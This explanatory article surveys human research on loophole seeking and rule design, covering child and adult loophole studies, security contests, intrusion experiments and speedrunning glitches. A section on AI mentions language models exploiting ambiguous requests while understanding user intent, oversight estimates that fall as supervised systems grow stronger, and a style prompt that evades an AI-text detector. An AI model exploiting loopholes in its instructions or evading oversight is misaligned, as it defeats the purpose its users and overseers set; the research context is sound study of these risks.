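# Human Experiments on the Capability Gap Between Rule Designers and Loophole Seekers

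## What are rule designers and loophole seekers, and why study them in people?

A loophole is an act that fits the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. Loopholes turn up in tax law, computer security, sport and family life, wherever one party sets limits that another would rather not follow. Scientific American's *Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’* describes one that Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard University, encountered at home. He told a five-year-old to put down a tablet, and the child set it on a table and kept watching videos.

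Ullman is the rule designer, the person or team that writes the constraints, builds the system or guards it. The child is the loophole seeker, the person, team or AI system trying to get what the constraints exist to prevent. Carrying the tablet off and watching it under the bedclothes would have been a violation, an act that breaks the letter of a rule, usually in the hope that nobody will notice. The order contained a flaw, a defect that a seeker can use whether or not anyone has found it yet. "Down" can mean "away", as the parent intended, or "out of your hands".

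It is harder to say how much such contests depend on skill. The capability gap is the difference in relevant skill between seeker and designer, leaving aside effort, knowledge and motive. In the tablet case, a five-year-old beat an adult who studies the human mind professionally, though the child was clearly not the more capable of the two.

### When people use loopholes

Ullman and the cognitive scientists Sophie Bridgers and Laura Schulz, with colleagues at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, have run a series of experiments on such episodes. Their main work on adults is Bridgers, Taliaferro and colleagues' *Loopholes: A window into value alignment and the communication of meaning* (2025), which reports three studies. The first found that loopholes are widespread and that people use them mostly on their equals and superiors.

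For the second study, the researchers wrote 36 short stories in which somebody receives a request and then complies, refuses or finds a loophole. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, describe one in which a boss wants "some paper" in the printer and a worker can fill it, decline, or add a single sheet. People reliably distinguished adding a single sheet from both alternatives. Murthy, Parece and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior*, reused ratings that 180 US adults had given for an early version of the paper, keeping only the stories in which the request came from someone with more power, such as a boss, mother or landlord. The raters expected almost no trouble after compliance, moderate trouble after refusal, and moderate trouble after a loophole, though less than after refusal.

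In the third study, participants predicted that people would be most likely to exploit a loophole when their goals conflict with the other party's and refusing would have bad consequences. In the printer story, a worker who is happy to fill the tray, or who can safely say no, has no reason to use a loophole.

People expect using a loophole to lead to only slightly less trouble than openly refusing. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) asked 360 US adults to rate the expected trouble in similar stories on a scale from 0 to 10. Half read about neutral matters. In one story, a man's housemate forbids him to bounce a ball in the kitchen, so he moves to the living room. These participants rated the trouble from a loophole about 1.1 points lower than from open refusal, and about 4.3 points higher than from compliance. The other half read about moral wrongs. In one story,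 a man steals a parcel from a neighbour's porch, a friend tells him to put it back, and he puts it back and takes a different one. For moral wrongs, the difference between a loophole and open refusal was only a quarter of a point, which could be due to chance. These wrongs included cheating, so someone who dodges an exam rule on a technicality probably can't expect much leniency.

Children learn to use loopholes early. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) surveyed 260 US parents about 425 children aged 3 to 18. The parents reported that 60% of the children used loopholes or had done so in the past, typically starting at five or six, peaking at seven or eight and tapering off at nine or ten. Parents can report only the loopholes they noticed and remember, so some of the later decline could be children getting better at using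 loopholes unnoticed. *Learning Loopholes*, a later set of four studies from the same group with 733 participants, also tested children directly. In one, as Scientific American reports, 108 children judged how much trouble a character would get into. Four-year-olds expected a loophole to bring as much trouble as defiance, while children aged five to eight expected it to bring less. In another, 140 children had to invent loopholes on the spot, and by the age of eight they could do so reliably.

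Adults find loopholes easily too. Murthy and colleagues gave 52 adults a definition of a loophole, three examples and a dozen stories each. Of their answers, 77.4% were true loopholes, meaning they fit a possible reading of the request but not the intended one.

How the seeker reasons is less certain. In a workshop paper also called *Loopholes*, Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues (2021) described a model in which the listener first works out what the speaker wants, as in any cooperative conversation. If acting on that meaning would leave the listener badly off, the listener begins a "loophole search", going back over the other possible meanings, weighing each by how useful it would be, and planning as though the speaker had intended the most useful one. In this model, the seeker understands the rule. The researchers proposed the model for future experiments to test.

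These studies explain why people look for loopholes, but they are much less informative about whether rule designers or loophole seekers win. Most participants judged or predicted the behavior of characters in stories, where the designers were parents and housemates who spoke one careless sentence and could not revise it. The stories also made open refusal the alternative to a loophole. People can sometimes break a rule in secret instead, and the ratings don't show how often they would prefer that to a loophole.

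### Why the question matters for AI

Developers of AI systems are also rule designers, since they write instructions, set training objectives, restrict access and build monitors. In 2021, Bridgers and colleagues wrote that a machine that defeats the purpose of its instructions isn't misunderstanding them on purpose, any more than a collapsing bridge is being lazy. That comparison fits less well now, because Choi and colleagues found that some language models exploited an ambiguous request while correctly predicting what the user meant.

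The deeper worry is that the loophole seeker may be more capable than the rule designer. A designer who can search for loopholes as well as the seeker has some hope of finding and closing them first. But developers may soon have to constrain systems that search better than they do, and they cannot then list in advance every act to forbid. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) makes rough estimates of how often oversight would succeed by treating it as a game between AI players of unequal strength. The players are rated on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should take about ten of every eleven points. The paper also considers a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer for the next step. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in a debating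 game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in a task about hidden back doors in code and 9.4% in a war game. The rates fell further when the supervised system was stronger. The spread between the games suggests that the same gap can matter much more in one contest than in another.

Researchers cannot stage the feared contest with people alone, because no volunteer is more capable than every human being. They can, however, study contests between people of differing ability as a proxy. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued for a broad version of this approach, in which people play the part of the AI. For instance, an experimenter can test a scheme in which two AI systems debate and a human judges by having two people debate instead. Their main reason was that the machine learning of the time could handle only simple tasks in video games, robotics and toy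 worlds, whereas the human difficulties might appear only in realistic discussion.

That reason mostly no longer applies, since today's models can hold such discussions themselves, but there are other reasons to study people. An experimenter can measure people's skill beforehand, vary what they know and what they stand to win, and ask them afterwards what they tried. People have also been attacking rules for far longer than AI systems have, and have left records of it.

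The results may not carry over to AI. When OpenAI announced the same paper, it was confident that lessons from human debaters would transfer to machine learning, but the paper itself gives some reason for caution. Irving and Askell guessed that debate might work only for judges above some threshold of ability, though they called this only an intuition. If contests over rules also have thresholds, many experiments on small gaps between people could accurately find mild effects and still mislead anyone who extends those findings to large gaps.

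### Advantages other than skill

Extrapolating from a human contest requires knowing why the seeker won, because a seeker can have at least five advantages that have nothing to do with talent.

- More time. Ullman spent a second or two on the wording of the order, and a child who wants to keep watching has the whole afternoon to think about it. Designers have other work and a date by which they must finish.
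- More people. A tax office may have a few dozen drafters, while every taxpayer in the country, and every adviser they hire, can read the result.
- Inside knowledge. An employee who knows which receipts the auditor never opens does not need to be clever.
- Stronger motive. The seeker keeps the whole gain from success, and the designer often draws the same salary whether the rule holds or not.
- Moving second. The designer has to commit to a rule before knowing how anyone will attack it, and the seeker begins by reading it. This advantage grows if the contest has many rounds and the seeker is an adaptive attacker, one who sees how the defence responds and changes the attack accordingly.

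A designer can have some of these advantages instead. An exam board knows where its cameras are, which candidates may not know, and a software company can repair a flaw the day it learns of it. Most real contests involve several advantages at once, and only an experiment that varies them one at a time can separate their effects.

Having more people search for loopholes can make a rule fail often even when none of them is more capable than its designer. Suppose an accountant writes a rule on travel expenses, and the firm has twenty clerks with the same training and talent as the accountant. Each clerk has a 10% chance of finding a loophole in an hour's search. If all twenty search independently for an hour, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An outsider who saw only the 88% might think the clerks were much more capable than the accountant, although the capability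 gap is zero by construction. A single clerk with twice the talent, and so a 20% chance, would succeed far less often than the group.

Assuming independence probably makes the figure too high, because clerks with the same training tend to have the same ideas. If all twenty had exactly the same ideas, the figure would fall back to 10%. The number of different things seekers try therefore matters more than the number of seekers, but few records of real contests include it.

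### What researchers measure, and where

Researchers mostly rely on three measures. One is the defeat rate, the share of attempts, or of rule systems attacked, in which the seeker succeeds. The choice of denominator can greatly change the result. In the expenses example, the defeat rate is 10% per clerk but 88% per rule.

Time to first success is the time before any seeker gets around the rule. It is more informative than recording only success or failure, because it distinguishes a rule that lasts minutes from one that lasts a month. It also depends on the number of seekers. A clerk with a one-in-ten chance of success each hour will need ten hours on average, while twenty such clerks searching at once will need little more than one hour, though they will work more hours in total. If a contest ends before anyone succeeds, the record gives only a lower limit on the time to first success.

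Sensitivity is the share of real evasions that a safeguard detects. It suits violations better than loopholes, since the child with the tablet acted openly and was no worse off for it. Sensitivity also depends on what the seeker does. *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, a blog post on software that flags AI-written text, describes a test in which the detector Pangram caught all 297 passages a model had written from basic prompts. When the prompt also asked for a particular author's style, an instruction that takes no special talent to write, Pangram missed 30 of 297, so its sensitivity dropped from 100% to about 90%.

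Calculating sensitivity requires knowing how many evasions there were. The same post mentions a study in which Pangram flagged 14.9% of recent research abstracts. Nobody knew how many of those abstracts came from an AI system, so the figure measures neither the false alarm rate nor sensitivity. Testers can get a known count by planting evasions themselves, but they then learn only about the kinds they thought to plant.

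The human evidence comes from four kinds of contest. In security competitions, organisers can set contestants of different ability against the same targets. These competitions include capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, in which teams exploit planted or real flaws to obtain a secret string. Speedrunners, who try to finish a video game as fast as possible, may search one fixed set of rules for decades. Exam cheats risk punishment, so their record consists largely of violations and omits the most successful cheats, who are never caught. Red teams attack a system on its owner's behalf to expose its weaknesses, and their exercises range from smuggling dummy weapons past guards to breaking the safeguards on AI models.

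## Do more capable breakers find more flaws?

Security contests look like the best place to test whether more capable breakers find more flaws, because many people of differing skill attack the same targets. Almost a thousand teams now compete in several hundred capture-the-flag contests a year. In *To Play or Not to Play*, Schneider, Neef and Koch (2026) look back on 20 years of these contests as members of a team at the Technical University of Berlin.

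Most contests follow one of two formats. In a Jeopardy contest, every team gets the same large set of puzzles in categories such as cryptography or web security, with at least five puzzles of increasing difficulty in each. Teams usually have 24 to 48 hours to solve as many as they can. In an attack-defence contest, every team receives an identical copy of a virtual machine, a simulated computer running about eight faulty services. Each team has to repair the faults in its own copy without breaking the services, while exploiting the same faults in everyone else's. The organisers place new flags in each round, so a team that leaves a fault open can keep losing flags. Attack-defence was more common 20 years ago, but Jeopardy contests are easier to host and have since overtaken it.

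Both formats are good for ranking breakers but reveal little about rule designers, because the organisers plant the flaws on purpose. An organiser who wants about a third of the teams to solve a puzzle can adjust its difficulty to suit, so the defeat rate doesn't measure how well anyone can secure a system. Attack-defence teams defend software that someone else deliberately made faulty. The rankings also reflect advantages other than talent. On-site contests may cap teams at five to ten members, whereas some online teams have 50 or more, and some teams have recently won with AI agents doing the solving.

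### A contest in which both sides compete

*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest that avoids this problem by having contestants write the systems as well as attack them. The paper analyses three of these contests from 2015 and 2016, with 156 teams in all. Each had three phases of about two weeks.

In the build phase, teams write a program to the organisers' specification, which includes security goals. They can use any programming language and tools. The program qualifies for the next phase if it passes the required correctness tests and the team has not deliberately made the code unreadable.

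In the break phase, teams can download every qualifying program, including its source code, and look for flaws. A team that thinks it has found one submits a test case to prove it. For an ordinary error, the contest software runs the test on the target and on the organisers' reference version (the oracle), and accepts the report only if the oracle passes and the target fails. Security flaws have their own automatic tests. A team can submit only a few test cases against any one program, so it benefits from examining many programs.

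In the fix phase, builders repair the flaws others reported. If one repair resolves several reports, the organisers count those reports as one flaw. They check by hand that each repair corrects only one mistake, since a builder could otherwise combine fixes for many flaws into one repair and lose points for only one flaw.

Builders earn points for passing tests and for efficiency. On a test of speed, for example, a program gets 50 × (*worst* − *v*) / (*worst* − *best*) points, where *v* is its time and *worst* and *best* are the slowest and fastest times in the contest, so the fastest program gets 50 points and the slowest gets none. Builders then lose points for every distinct flaw. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016), an earlier paper on the 2015 contests, lists the deductions as 25 points for an ordinary error, 50 for a crash from misuse of memory, and 100 for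 any other security flaw.

Breaking teams gain the points a builder loses for a flaw, and teams that find the same flaw split those points. If four teams find a security flaw, the builder loses 100 points once and each breaking team gets 25, no more than for an ordinary error that nobody else noticed. The split rewards teams for finding flaws that others miss and removes their incentive to share discoveries.

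Contestants built a different system in each of the three contests. The first was a program that logs who enters and leaves the rooms of an art gallery, and the attacker could copy and alter the log file but did not have its secret key. The second was a bank and a cash machine that communicate over a network, with an attacker in the middle who could read, change or insert messages. The third was a database whose users can grant one another permission to read or change data, and the attacker was a user trying to exceed those permissions.

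| | Gallery log (spring 2015) | Cash machine (autumn 2015) | Shared database (autumn 2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contestants | 156 | 145 | 105 |
| Teams that built a qualifying program | 61 | 40 | 29 |
| Breaking teams | 65 | 43 | 33 |
| Breaking teams that had built a qualifying program | 58 | 35 | 22 |
| Reports of flaws accepted | 9,482 | 2,482 | 2,046 |
| Repairs submitted | 375 | 166 | 320 |
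| Accepted reports that the repairs dealt with | 2,252 | 966 | 926 |

Most contestants were finishing a series of online cybersecurity courses and had been programming for nine or ten years on average. University students joined them in the second and third contests. Since most teams both built and broke, the two sides had similar talent overall and about the same amount of time. The breakers still had two of the advantages unrelated to skill. They moved second, after seeing the builders' code, and they outnumbered the builders of any one program, since about 65 teams could attack each gallery log.

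### What protected the builders

The builders' choice of programming language made a large difference. Parker and colleagues estimated that programs in C and C++ were 11 times as likely as programs in other statically typed languages, such as Java and Go, to have a security flaw that somebody found. In a statically typed language, the type of each piece of data is fixed before the program runs.

The factor of 11 is a ratio of odds, which can make the difference in risk sound larger than it is. Breakers found security flaws in 17 of the 21 C and C++ programs, or 81%, so the odds were 17 to 4. Dividing those odds by 11 gives about a 28% chance of breakers finding a flaw, a reduction of roughly two thirds. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with anything from a twofold to a fiftyfold difference in the odds. Dynamically typed languages such as Python also seemed safer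 than C, though that difference could be due to chance.

C and C++ let programmers manage the computer's memory directly, and a slip can crash the program or hand control of it to an attacker. Most other languages prevent such slips automatically. In the 2015 contests, Ruef and colleagues traced almost all the extra insecurity of C and C++ to these errors. A builder who picks a safer language removes this whole class of flaws, so even a more capable breaker gains nothing by looking for them. But C and C++ programs ran faster, and their builders scored 112 to 133 points more before the attacks began, slightly more than they would lose for a single security flaw.

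The type of program mattered even more than the language it was written in. Compared with the gallery log, the odds that somebody would find a security flaw were about 32 times higher for the database and about 100 times higher for the cash machine. Parker and colleagues warn that the cash-machine estimate is inflated, because breakers found flaws in almost every program in that contest and odds rise steeply as a rate approaches 100%. They suggest that the cash machine was hard to defend because its attacker could interact with the running system, whereas the gallery log's attacker had only a file.

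Many of the builders who did well used established encryption libraries, preferably ones with few settings to get wrong. To defeat one of the cash-machine programs, rivals would have had to break OpenSSL, the encryption library it used. The programs that failed often had no encryption or used a home-made version. Two teams of equal talent can therefore be very unevenly matched if one of them uses defences written by specialists.

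Builders of the shared database had little existing code to reuse, because few libraries could handle its particular system of permissions. The best teams put every permission check into a single piece of code. Others repeated the checks for each command and missed some combination of conditions. Many, for instance, let a user keep a permission after the person who granted it had lost that same permission.

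Parker and colleagues saw only tests of edge cases among the reports on these databases, and no sophisticated attacks. Edge cases are unusual inputs that a builder might not have considered, and a breaker needed to find only one that the builder had missed. Attacks on the cash machines could be much cleverer. One team worked out a customer's balance by watching which withdrawals failed. Yet breaking teams found more security flaws in the databases, partly because the rules allowed more reports per target and because the same test often worked against several programs.

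### A loophole in the contest's own rules

The organisers were also rule designers, and they had taken care to prevent cheating. They wrote the contest website in a language that rules out many common flaws, and used a computer-checked proof to show that users could reach only their own data. They also analysed how teams might collude, and designed the scoring so that teams would not benefit from most of these schemes.

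The flaw they missed was in their definition of a security problem. In the database contest, a program that wrongly refused a legitimate request counted as insecure, because its data had become unavailable to someone entitled to it. A breaker could use an ordinary error to make the target's stored data differ from the oracle's. The target could then appear to refuse requests it should have accepted, so an error worth 25 points could earn 100. The reports met the published test for a security flaw but defeated its purpose, which makes this a loophole in the same sense as the tablet on the table.

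The organisers realised this only after the contest. They reclassified the affected reports as ordinary errors for their analysis, but that could not undo any effect on how the breakers had spent their time. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that breakers might have spent more time on genuine security flaws if the rules had been right.

These designers were security researchers who had thought about incentives for years and had already run the contest with two other problems. They were probably more capable than most of the contestants. Thirty-three breaking teams, competing for points, tested a new set of rules. Some of those teams may have found the loophole by accident without recognising it, since they would have seen only that a report had scored well.

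### What distinguished the better breakers

Parker and colleagues used regression to find out what the more successful of the 141 breaking teams had in common. The method estimates how much an outcome differs with each factor when the other factors in the model stay the same. They considered eight factors, tried every combination, and kept the one that best balanced accuracy with simplicity. Three factors remained in the model for the number of security flaws a team found:

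- Team size. Each extra member went with about 1.2 more security flaws, with a margin of uncertainty from 0.4 to 2.0.
- Building. Teams that had built a qualifying program found about 4.0 more than those that had not, with a margin from 0.1 to 7.9.
- The contest. Teams found about 3.7 more in the cash-machine contest than in the gallery contest, and about 9.6 more in the database contest.

The model accounted for about 20% of the variation between teams, and the other 80% came from luck and other things the researchers did not measure. None of the eight factors measured how many hours a team worked, for example, so a large team and a hard-working one could easily look alike.

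Specialised tools gave no significant advantage. Thirty-four of the teams said they used methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program random or malformed input, or static analysis, which searches code for suspicious patterns. These tools find generic faults such as crashes well. But most of the security flaws in the contests were in the logic of a particular program, such as a missing check on who could grant a permission, and finding them required understanding what the program was supposed to do.

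Larger teams did better, since members can divide up the programs and read more code. But extra breakers also tend to find the same flaws as others. In the gallery contest, 375 repairs dealt with 2,252 reports, an average of six reports per mistake. The average was also about six in the cash-machine contest and about three in the database contest. Some of these duplicates came from a single team reporting one mistake in several ways. Even so, they suggest that it would be badly wrong here to assume independent searchers, the assumption that gave the twenty clerks in the expenses example an 88% chance of success. A new member can raise a team's own count without adding much to the number of different flaws found by all the teams together.

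Neither team size nor who built first was randomized, so the regressions show associations, not causes. A five-member team, for example, may have attracted its members because its leader was already good. Nearly all the contestants had chosen to study cybersecurity, and professional attackers may behave differently.

Another weakness is that many builders never repaired anything, so the repairs covered only about a quarter of the accepted reports in the gallery contest and less than half in the others. Teams far from the lead had little to gain, and students on the online course may already have had enough points to pass. Offering prizes to some lower-ranked teams in the third contest did not help. Another contest has since deducted points repeatedly for as long as a flaw stays open, which seems to have worked better. Without repairs, the researchers could not tell reliably which teams had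 found the same flaw, so they had to analyse each breaker's results from before the fix phase. Those results give full credit for obvious flaws that dozens of teams noticed. A measure that favoured rare discoveries, as the scoring rules were meant to, might have shown a larger role for skill.

### How long a breach takes

In a series of experiments in the 1990s, researchers at Chalmers University of Technology let students attack a real computer system and asked them to record what they tried and how long it took. These records provided data on effort, which the later contests lacked.

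Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993), in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, report a pilot on 22 networked workstations that other people were using. The researchers planted no flaws. They wanted to measure a system's security by the effort needed to break it, where effort included the attacker's skill, education and experience as well as the time and money spent. They did not know how to combine these factors into one measure, so they recruited final-year students with similar expertise and a strong interest in computers.

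Thirteen students filed 37 reports of attacks and 25 reports of successful breaches over seven weeks. About two thirds of their methods were standard ones that they apparently knew before the experiment. Nine of the thirteen tried the same well-known method, and all nine succeeded. Almost half of the reports came in the first few days, and after about five weeks activity had fallen so far that the researchers set a closing date to revive it. The pilot shows how quickly motivated people can use up what they already know, though Olovsson and colleagues did not put much weight on the totals because the reports were too patchy.

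Later experiments produced enough data for a model. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) proposes that an attack passes through three phases. Attackers first learn about the system and seldom succeed. They then work through standard attacks, with a much better chance of success. When those run out, they have to innovate, and success becomes rare again. A companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes any breach in the learning phase to luck.

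During the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, which means the chance of success in the next hour stayed constant however long the attacker had been trying. Engineers use the same distribution to model the failure of some machine parts, and Jonsson and Olovsson suggested that these engineering methods might also work for security.

In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) use an average from Jonsson's experiments of about four hours per breach for a pair of non-professional attackers. They could not tell whether the pair worked four hours combined or four hours each, so a breach may take eight hours of work in total. If the time to a breach is exponentially distributed with a mean of four hours, a pair has about a 22% chance of a breach in any given hour and an 86% chance within eight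 hours. These figures apply only while the pair still has standard attacks to try. Extending them to a month would wrongly assume that attackers never run out of known methods.

If Jonsson and Olovsson pooled the times from all students, a good exponential fit also suggests that the students did not differ greatly in speed while using standard methods. If some had been much faster than others, the pooled times would have included more very short and very long waits than a single exponential distribution allows. A modest amount of data could still hide moderate differences.

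Skill may matter more once breakers have exhausted the standard methods. Jonsson and Janczewski (1997), in *A Taxonomy and Overview of Information Security Experiments*, describe what appears to be the same exercise, in which students began with no special knowledge of security and normally spent 40 to 80 hours on it. They found that the outcome depended heavily on the student. An interested and skilful one might start writing new attack tools, while others only found and used existing ones. However, nobody measured interest and skill separately.

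### How much does skill itself predict?

In the later contests, the best sign that skill matters is that teams that had built a qualifying program found more flaws than teams that had not. Writing a cash machine program may have taught them where such programs go wrong, in which case the extra flaws came from knowledge that anyone could acquire in two weeks. Alternatively, qualifying may have identified the better programmers. Of the 26 breaking teams without a qualifying program, 18 had tried to build one and failed, and eight had not tried. The comparison is therefore largely between teams that succeeded at programming and teams that did not, and Parker and colleagues suggest that general programming ability may help with breaking.

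More direct measures of skill predicted breakers' results less well. The final model for security flaws did not include average years of programming. In a separate model of total breaking points, which also counts ordinary errors, each additional year was associated with about 88 more points, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. Ruef and colleagues, who had only the 2015 contests, reported that knowledge of C helped breakers. When Parker and colleagues added the third contest, the estimated effect of knowing C was negative and could easily have been due to chance, because the few teams in which nobody knew C happened to do unusually well.

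Skill may still matter despite these weak results. Years of programming are a poor measure of talent for breaking systems, since someone can write accounting software for 20 years without ever trying to misuse it. The model also used each team's average, which can hide one outstanding member.

The regressions also don't measure the capability gap, because they analyse breakers and builders separately. The contests could provide a much better test. The gallery contest alone had 65 breaking teams and 61 programs, which gives nearly 4,000 pairings, and most of the breaking teams also had a building score that could serve as a rough measure of ability. Researchers could compare the two teams' scores in each pairing and record whether the attack succeeded, which would show how the defeat rate changes as the gap widens.

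On current evidence, the best predictor of how many security flaws a team will find is the system it attacks. Having built something similar predicts about as large an increase as three extra team members, though the evidence for team size is firmer. Years of programming experience add little to the prediction.

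## What do speedrunners find in decades of searching, and what do they miss?

Players of some old video games have had 40 years to look for flaws in a program that never changes, compared with about two weeks for the breakers in the programming contests. Speedrunners, who race to finish these games, often use glitches, which are faults that make a game behave in ways its developers did not intend. Speedrunning emerged in the 1990s. In *We Call This Controller Skip*, Cook, Charity and colleagues (2025) count more than 5.4 million runs and 2.4 million registered users on speedrun.com, the most popular website for organising and sharing runs.

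Using a glitch usually exploits a loophole rather than breaking a rule, because the game's code is the rule as written and the console runs whatever the code allows. A player who gets through a wall by pressing ordinary buttons defeats the wall's purpose while staying within the code.

Speedrunners also write their own rules, which divide each game's runs into categories. In an "any%" run, the player may reach the ending by any means, including glitches. A 100% run usually also requires most of the optional goals, and a glitchless run forbids glitches. Some categories ban only one kind of glitch, such as glitches that take the player outside the level's boundaries. Players settle these rules case by case and can revise them after seeing what someone has found, whereas Nintendo could not change a cartridge it had already sold.

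Glitches save much more time in some games than in others. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the record with glitches allowed (any%) is only about eight seconds faster than the glitchless record of just over five minutes. In *Super Mario World*, players can finish in 41 seconds without completing any levels. They arrange objects on the screen in precise positions, which the console then runs as an instruction to show the closing credits.

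Looking for new glitches is called glitch hunting, and many hunters rely on tool-assisted speedruns. In these runs, a player writes out every button press in advance, adjusting the inputs frame by frame, and software plays them back with perfect timing. Cook and colleagues point out that this attention to detail turns up tricks nobody would notice in normal play. Hunters also take the game's code apart, try things that have broken similar games, and attempt to recreate odd events that other players report.

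Luck also plays a large part. Players of one *Legend of Zelda* game suspected for years that they could get past a certain barrier. Somebody then did it by accident, and it took more years to reproduce.

### Six months to design, 40 years to search

Nintendo released *Super Mario Bros.* in September 1985. Its first specifications were dated 20 February 1985, according to *Original Super Mario Developers*, an interview by former Nintendo president Satoru Iwata. The game's creator, Shigeru Miyamoto, recalls in the interview that they had the game on a chip six months later. The team had seven or eight members, according to *Miyamoto/Tezuka/Kondo discuss Super Mario Bros. 1/3 dev, talk cut ideas and content*, the fan site GoNintendo's summary of another interview.

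Takashi Tezuka drew levels for the game on graph paper and received a playable version from the programmers the next day. To move a block by one space, he laid tracing paper over the drawing and marked the change. In a newspaper interview translated in shmuplations' *Super Mario Bros* (2015), Tezuka explains that people rarely play the way a designer expects, so he watched them and adjusted the levels. The designers tested their work on players, but they had only a few months and were mainly trying to make the levels enjoyable.

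About 2,180 people have submitted times for the game since 2002. If each spent 100 hours on it, the total is 218,000 hours, compared with roughly 8,000 for eight developers working normal weeks for six months. The true ratio could be very different, because Tezuka's team also worked on holidays and most runners practise known tricks instead of looking for new ones.

The players also have much better tools. They can pause the game at any frame, return to a saved moment, and read a reconstruction of its code, which is only about 8,000 lines long. TASVideos, an archive of tool-assisted runs, describes a program that uses a simplified model of Mario's movement to try every possible sequence of button presses. The program can find the best way to enter a wall, for example, but it can't solve a whole level, because an ordinary computer runs out of memory after about a billion positions.

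The dates of record runs show when players first managed to use some of the main glitches in competition:

| Date of record | Time | What was new in the run |
|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | 5:00.355 | Making a pipe lead to the wrong place; jumping off a wall |
| June 2014 | 4:57.693 | Bouncing off an enemy to skip an animation at the end of a level |
| October 2016 | 4:57.194 | Skipping the flag-lowering animation (the flagpole glitch) |
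| September 2018 | 4:55.913 | Passing through a solid pipe to reach a shortcut sooner |
| November 2020 | 4:55.430 | A faster version of the 2014 trick |
| April 2021 | 4:54.948 | The flagpole glitch in a harder level |
| September 2023 | 4:54.631 | A faster version of the wrong-pipe trick |

Players knew about some of these glitches long before anyone could perform them by hand. Tool-assisted runs already included the flagpole glitch, but players thought a person could not perform it. Kotaku's *New Glitch Reignites The Super Mario Bros Speedrun Race* reports that a glitch hunter called Sockfolder then wrote a program to search for a manageable set of movements, and two runners broke the record within a week. A player demonstrated a version of the 2023 trick with computer assistance in 2018. Kotaku later reported that the community had assumed no human could perform it, but players eventually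 found an easier method.

Speedrunners have been poor judges of how much time was left to save. In April 2016 the record holder, known as darbian, completed what he had intended to be his "perfect" run. He and others have since taken almost three seconds off that time.

By 2021, though, there were good reasons to think the search was nearly over. In eugames' *The Super Mario Bros speedrunning community just broke the 4 minute and*, Niftski, the first player to finish in under 4:55, pointed out that nobody had found a new way to save time in the tool-assisted run since December 2010. Niftski therefore thought a 4:53 was very unlikely any time soon, and that forecast has held. The current record, from 31 October 2026, is 4:54.299. The best tool-assisted run under the rules for human players is only two frames (about a thirtieth of a second) faster.

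### Flaws that the standard lists left out

In *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (2024), Forward, Limmer and colleagues at the University of Bristol studied what kinds of flaws players had found. They took 237 glitches in four Mario games from a fan-written encyclopedia, worked out what programming mistake would explain each one, and matched it to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of types of software defect.

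When Mario runs into a wall in *Super Mario Bros.*, he sinks slightly into it before the game pushes him back out. Players can wall jump because the game checks whether Mario can jump before it corrects his position. For a moment his foot is on the edge of a brick inside the wall, which counts as solid ground, so he can jump again. Forward and colleagues classified this as doing things in the wrong order, a mistake that also occurs in ordinary software.

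The largest group, 45% of the glitches, involved timing or leftover information. In *Super Mario 64*, for instance, a race begins when Mario comes near his opponent, but the clock doesn't start until he lands. A player who flies from cannon to cannon and lands at the finish wins with a recorded time of zero seconds.

Seven kinds of weakness had no match in the standard list, and together they account for about a quarter of the glitches.

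| New kind of weakness | Glitches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Badly drawn boundaries | 20 | Mario jumps off a boundary wall onto a roof he should not be able to reach |
| Correct but surprising behavior | 14 | Mario enters a pipe too early and loses a life after he has gone in |
| Too many objects | 9 | The game has no room to load an enemy properly, so it is invisible |
| Leaving a state too early | 5 | Mario gets off a shell at once, and the level's music starts again |
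| Wrongly shared behavior | 5 | A flying bullet behaves like a lift |
| Bad correction of an impossible position | 3 | The game pushes Mario out of one wall and through another |
| Failure to check again | 2 | A growing vine stops when it leaves the screen |

The standard list has no entry that would have prompted a designer to check for any of these. Several of them probably occur outside games, and Forward and colleagues suggest that some could fit under existing headings if those were broader. Badly drawn boundaries are harder to apply to other software, since most of it has no character moving around in it. Two earlier classifications of game glitches had similar categories, so at least this kind is not unique to Mario.

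Comparing the games gives some idea of what more experienced designers achieve. Basic errors in handling numbers, memory and input caused half of the known glitches in the 1985 game, but only 5% of those in *Super Mario 64*, released in 1996. Forward and colleagues suggest that experience and a better programming language helped. But the share of glitches involving timing and leftover information rose from 28% to 54%, and the number of known glitches rose from 32 to 115. The later game had a larger team, but its code is over 600,000 lines long, so its parts could interact in far more ways.

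These totals also reflect how hard people searched and what they thought worth writing down. The researchers reproduced all but three of the glitches in the first three games. They lacked the skill to reproduce those in *Super Mario 64*, so they relied on other players' videos. They inferred the causes from what happened on screen, without reading the code. Their list doesn't record how many hours each find took, so it can't show whether better players find more glitches or just spend longer looking.

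### How quickly do records improve?

Record times offer a much longer series of dated results. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected 1,731 records in 25 categories, all from popular games with at least 50 records each. They found that improvements shrink in a regular way. If *R*ₜ is the record numbered *t* in a category, their model is

log(log(*R*ₜ / *R*ₜ₊₁)) = α + β log *t* + ε

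where α and β vary from one category to another and ε is random variation. For small improvements, the inner logarithm is almost equal to the fraction of time saved. The model therefore makes the typical fraction saved equal to *A* × *t*ᵝ, where *A* is *e* raised to the power α. This is a power law, because the record number appears raised to a fixed power.

Across the first 50 records in each category, α averaged −2.48 and β averaged −0.93. With those values, the first improvement typically cuts the record by about 8%, the tenth by about 1%, and the fiftieth by about 0.2%, or roughly half a second in a five-minute run. Each time the record number doubles, the typical improvement falls by almost half.

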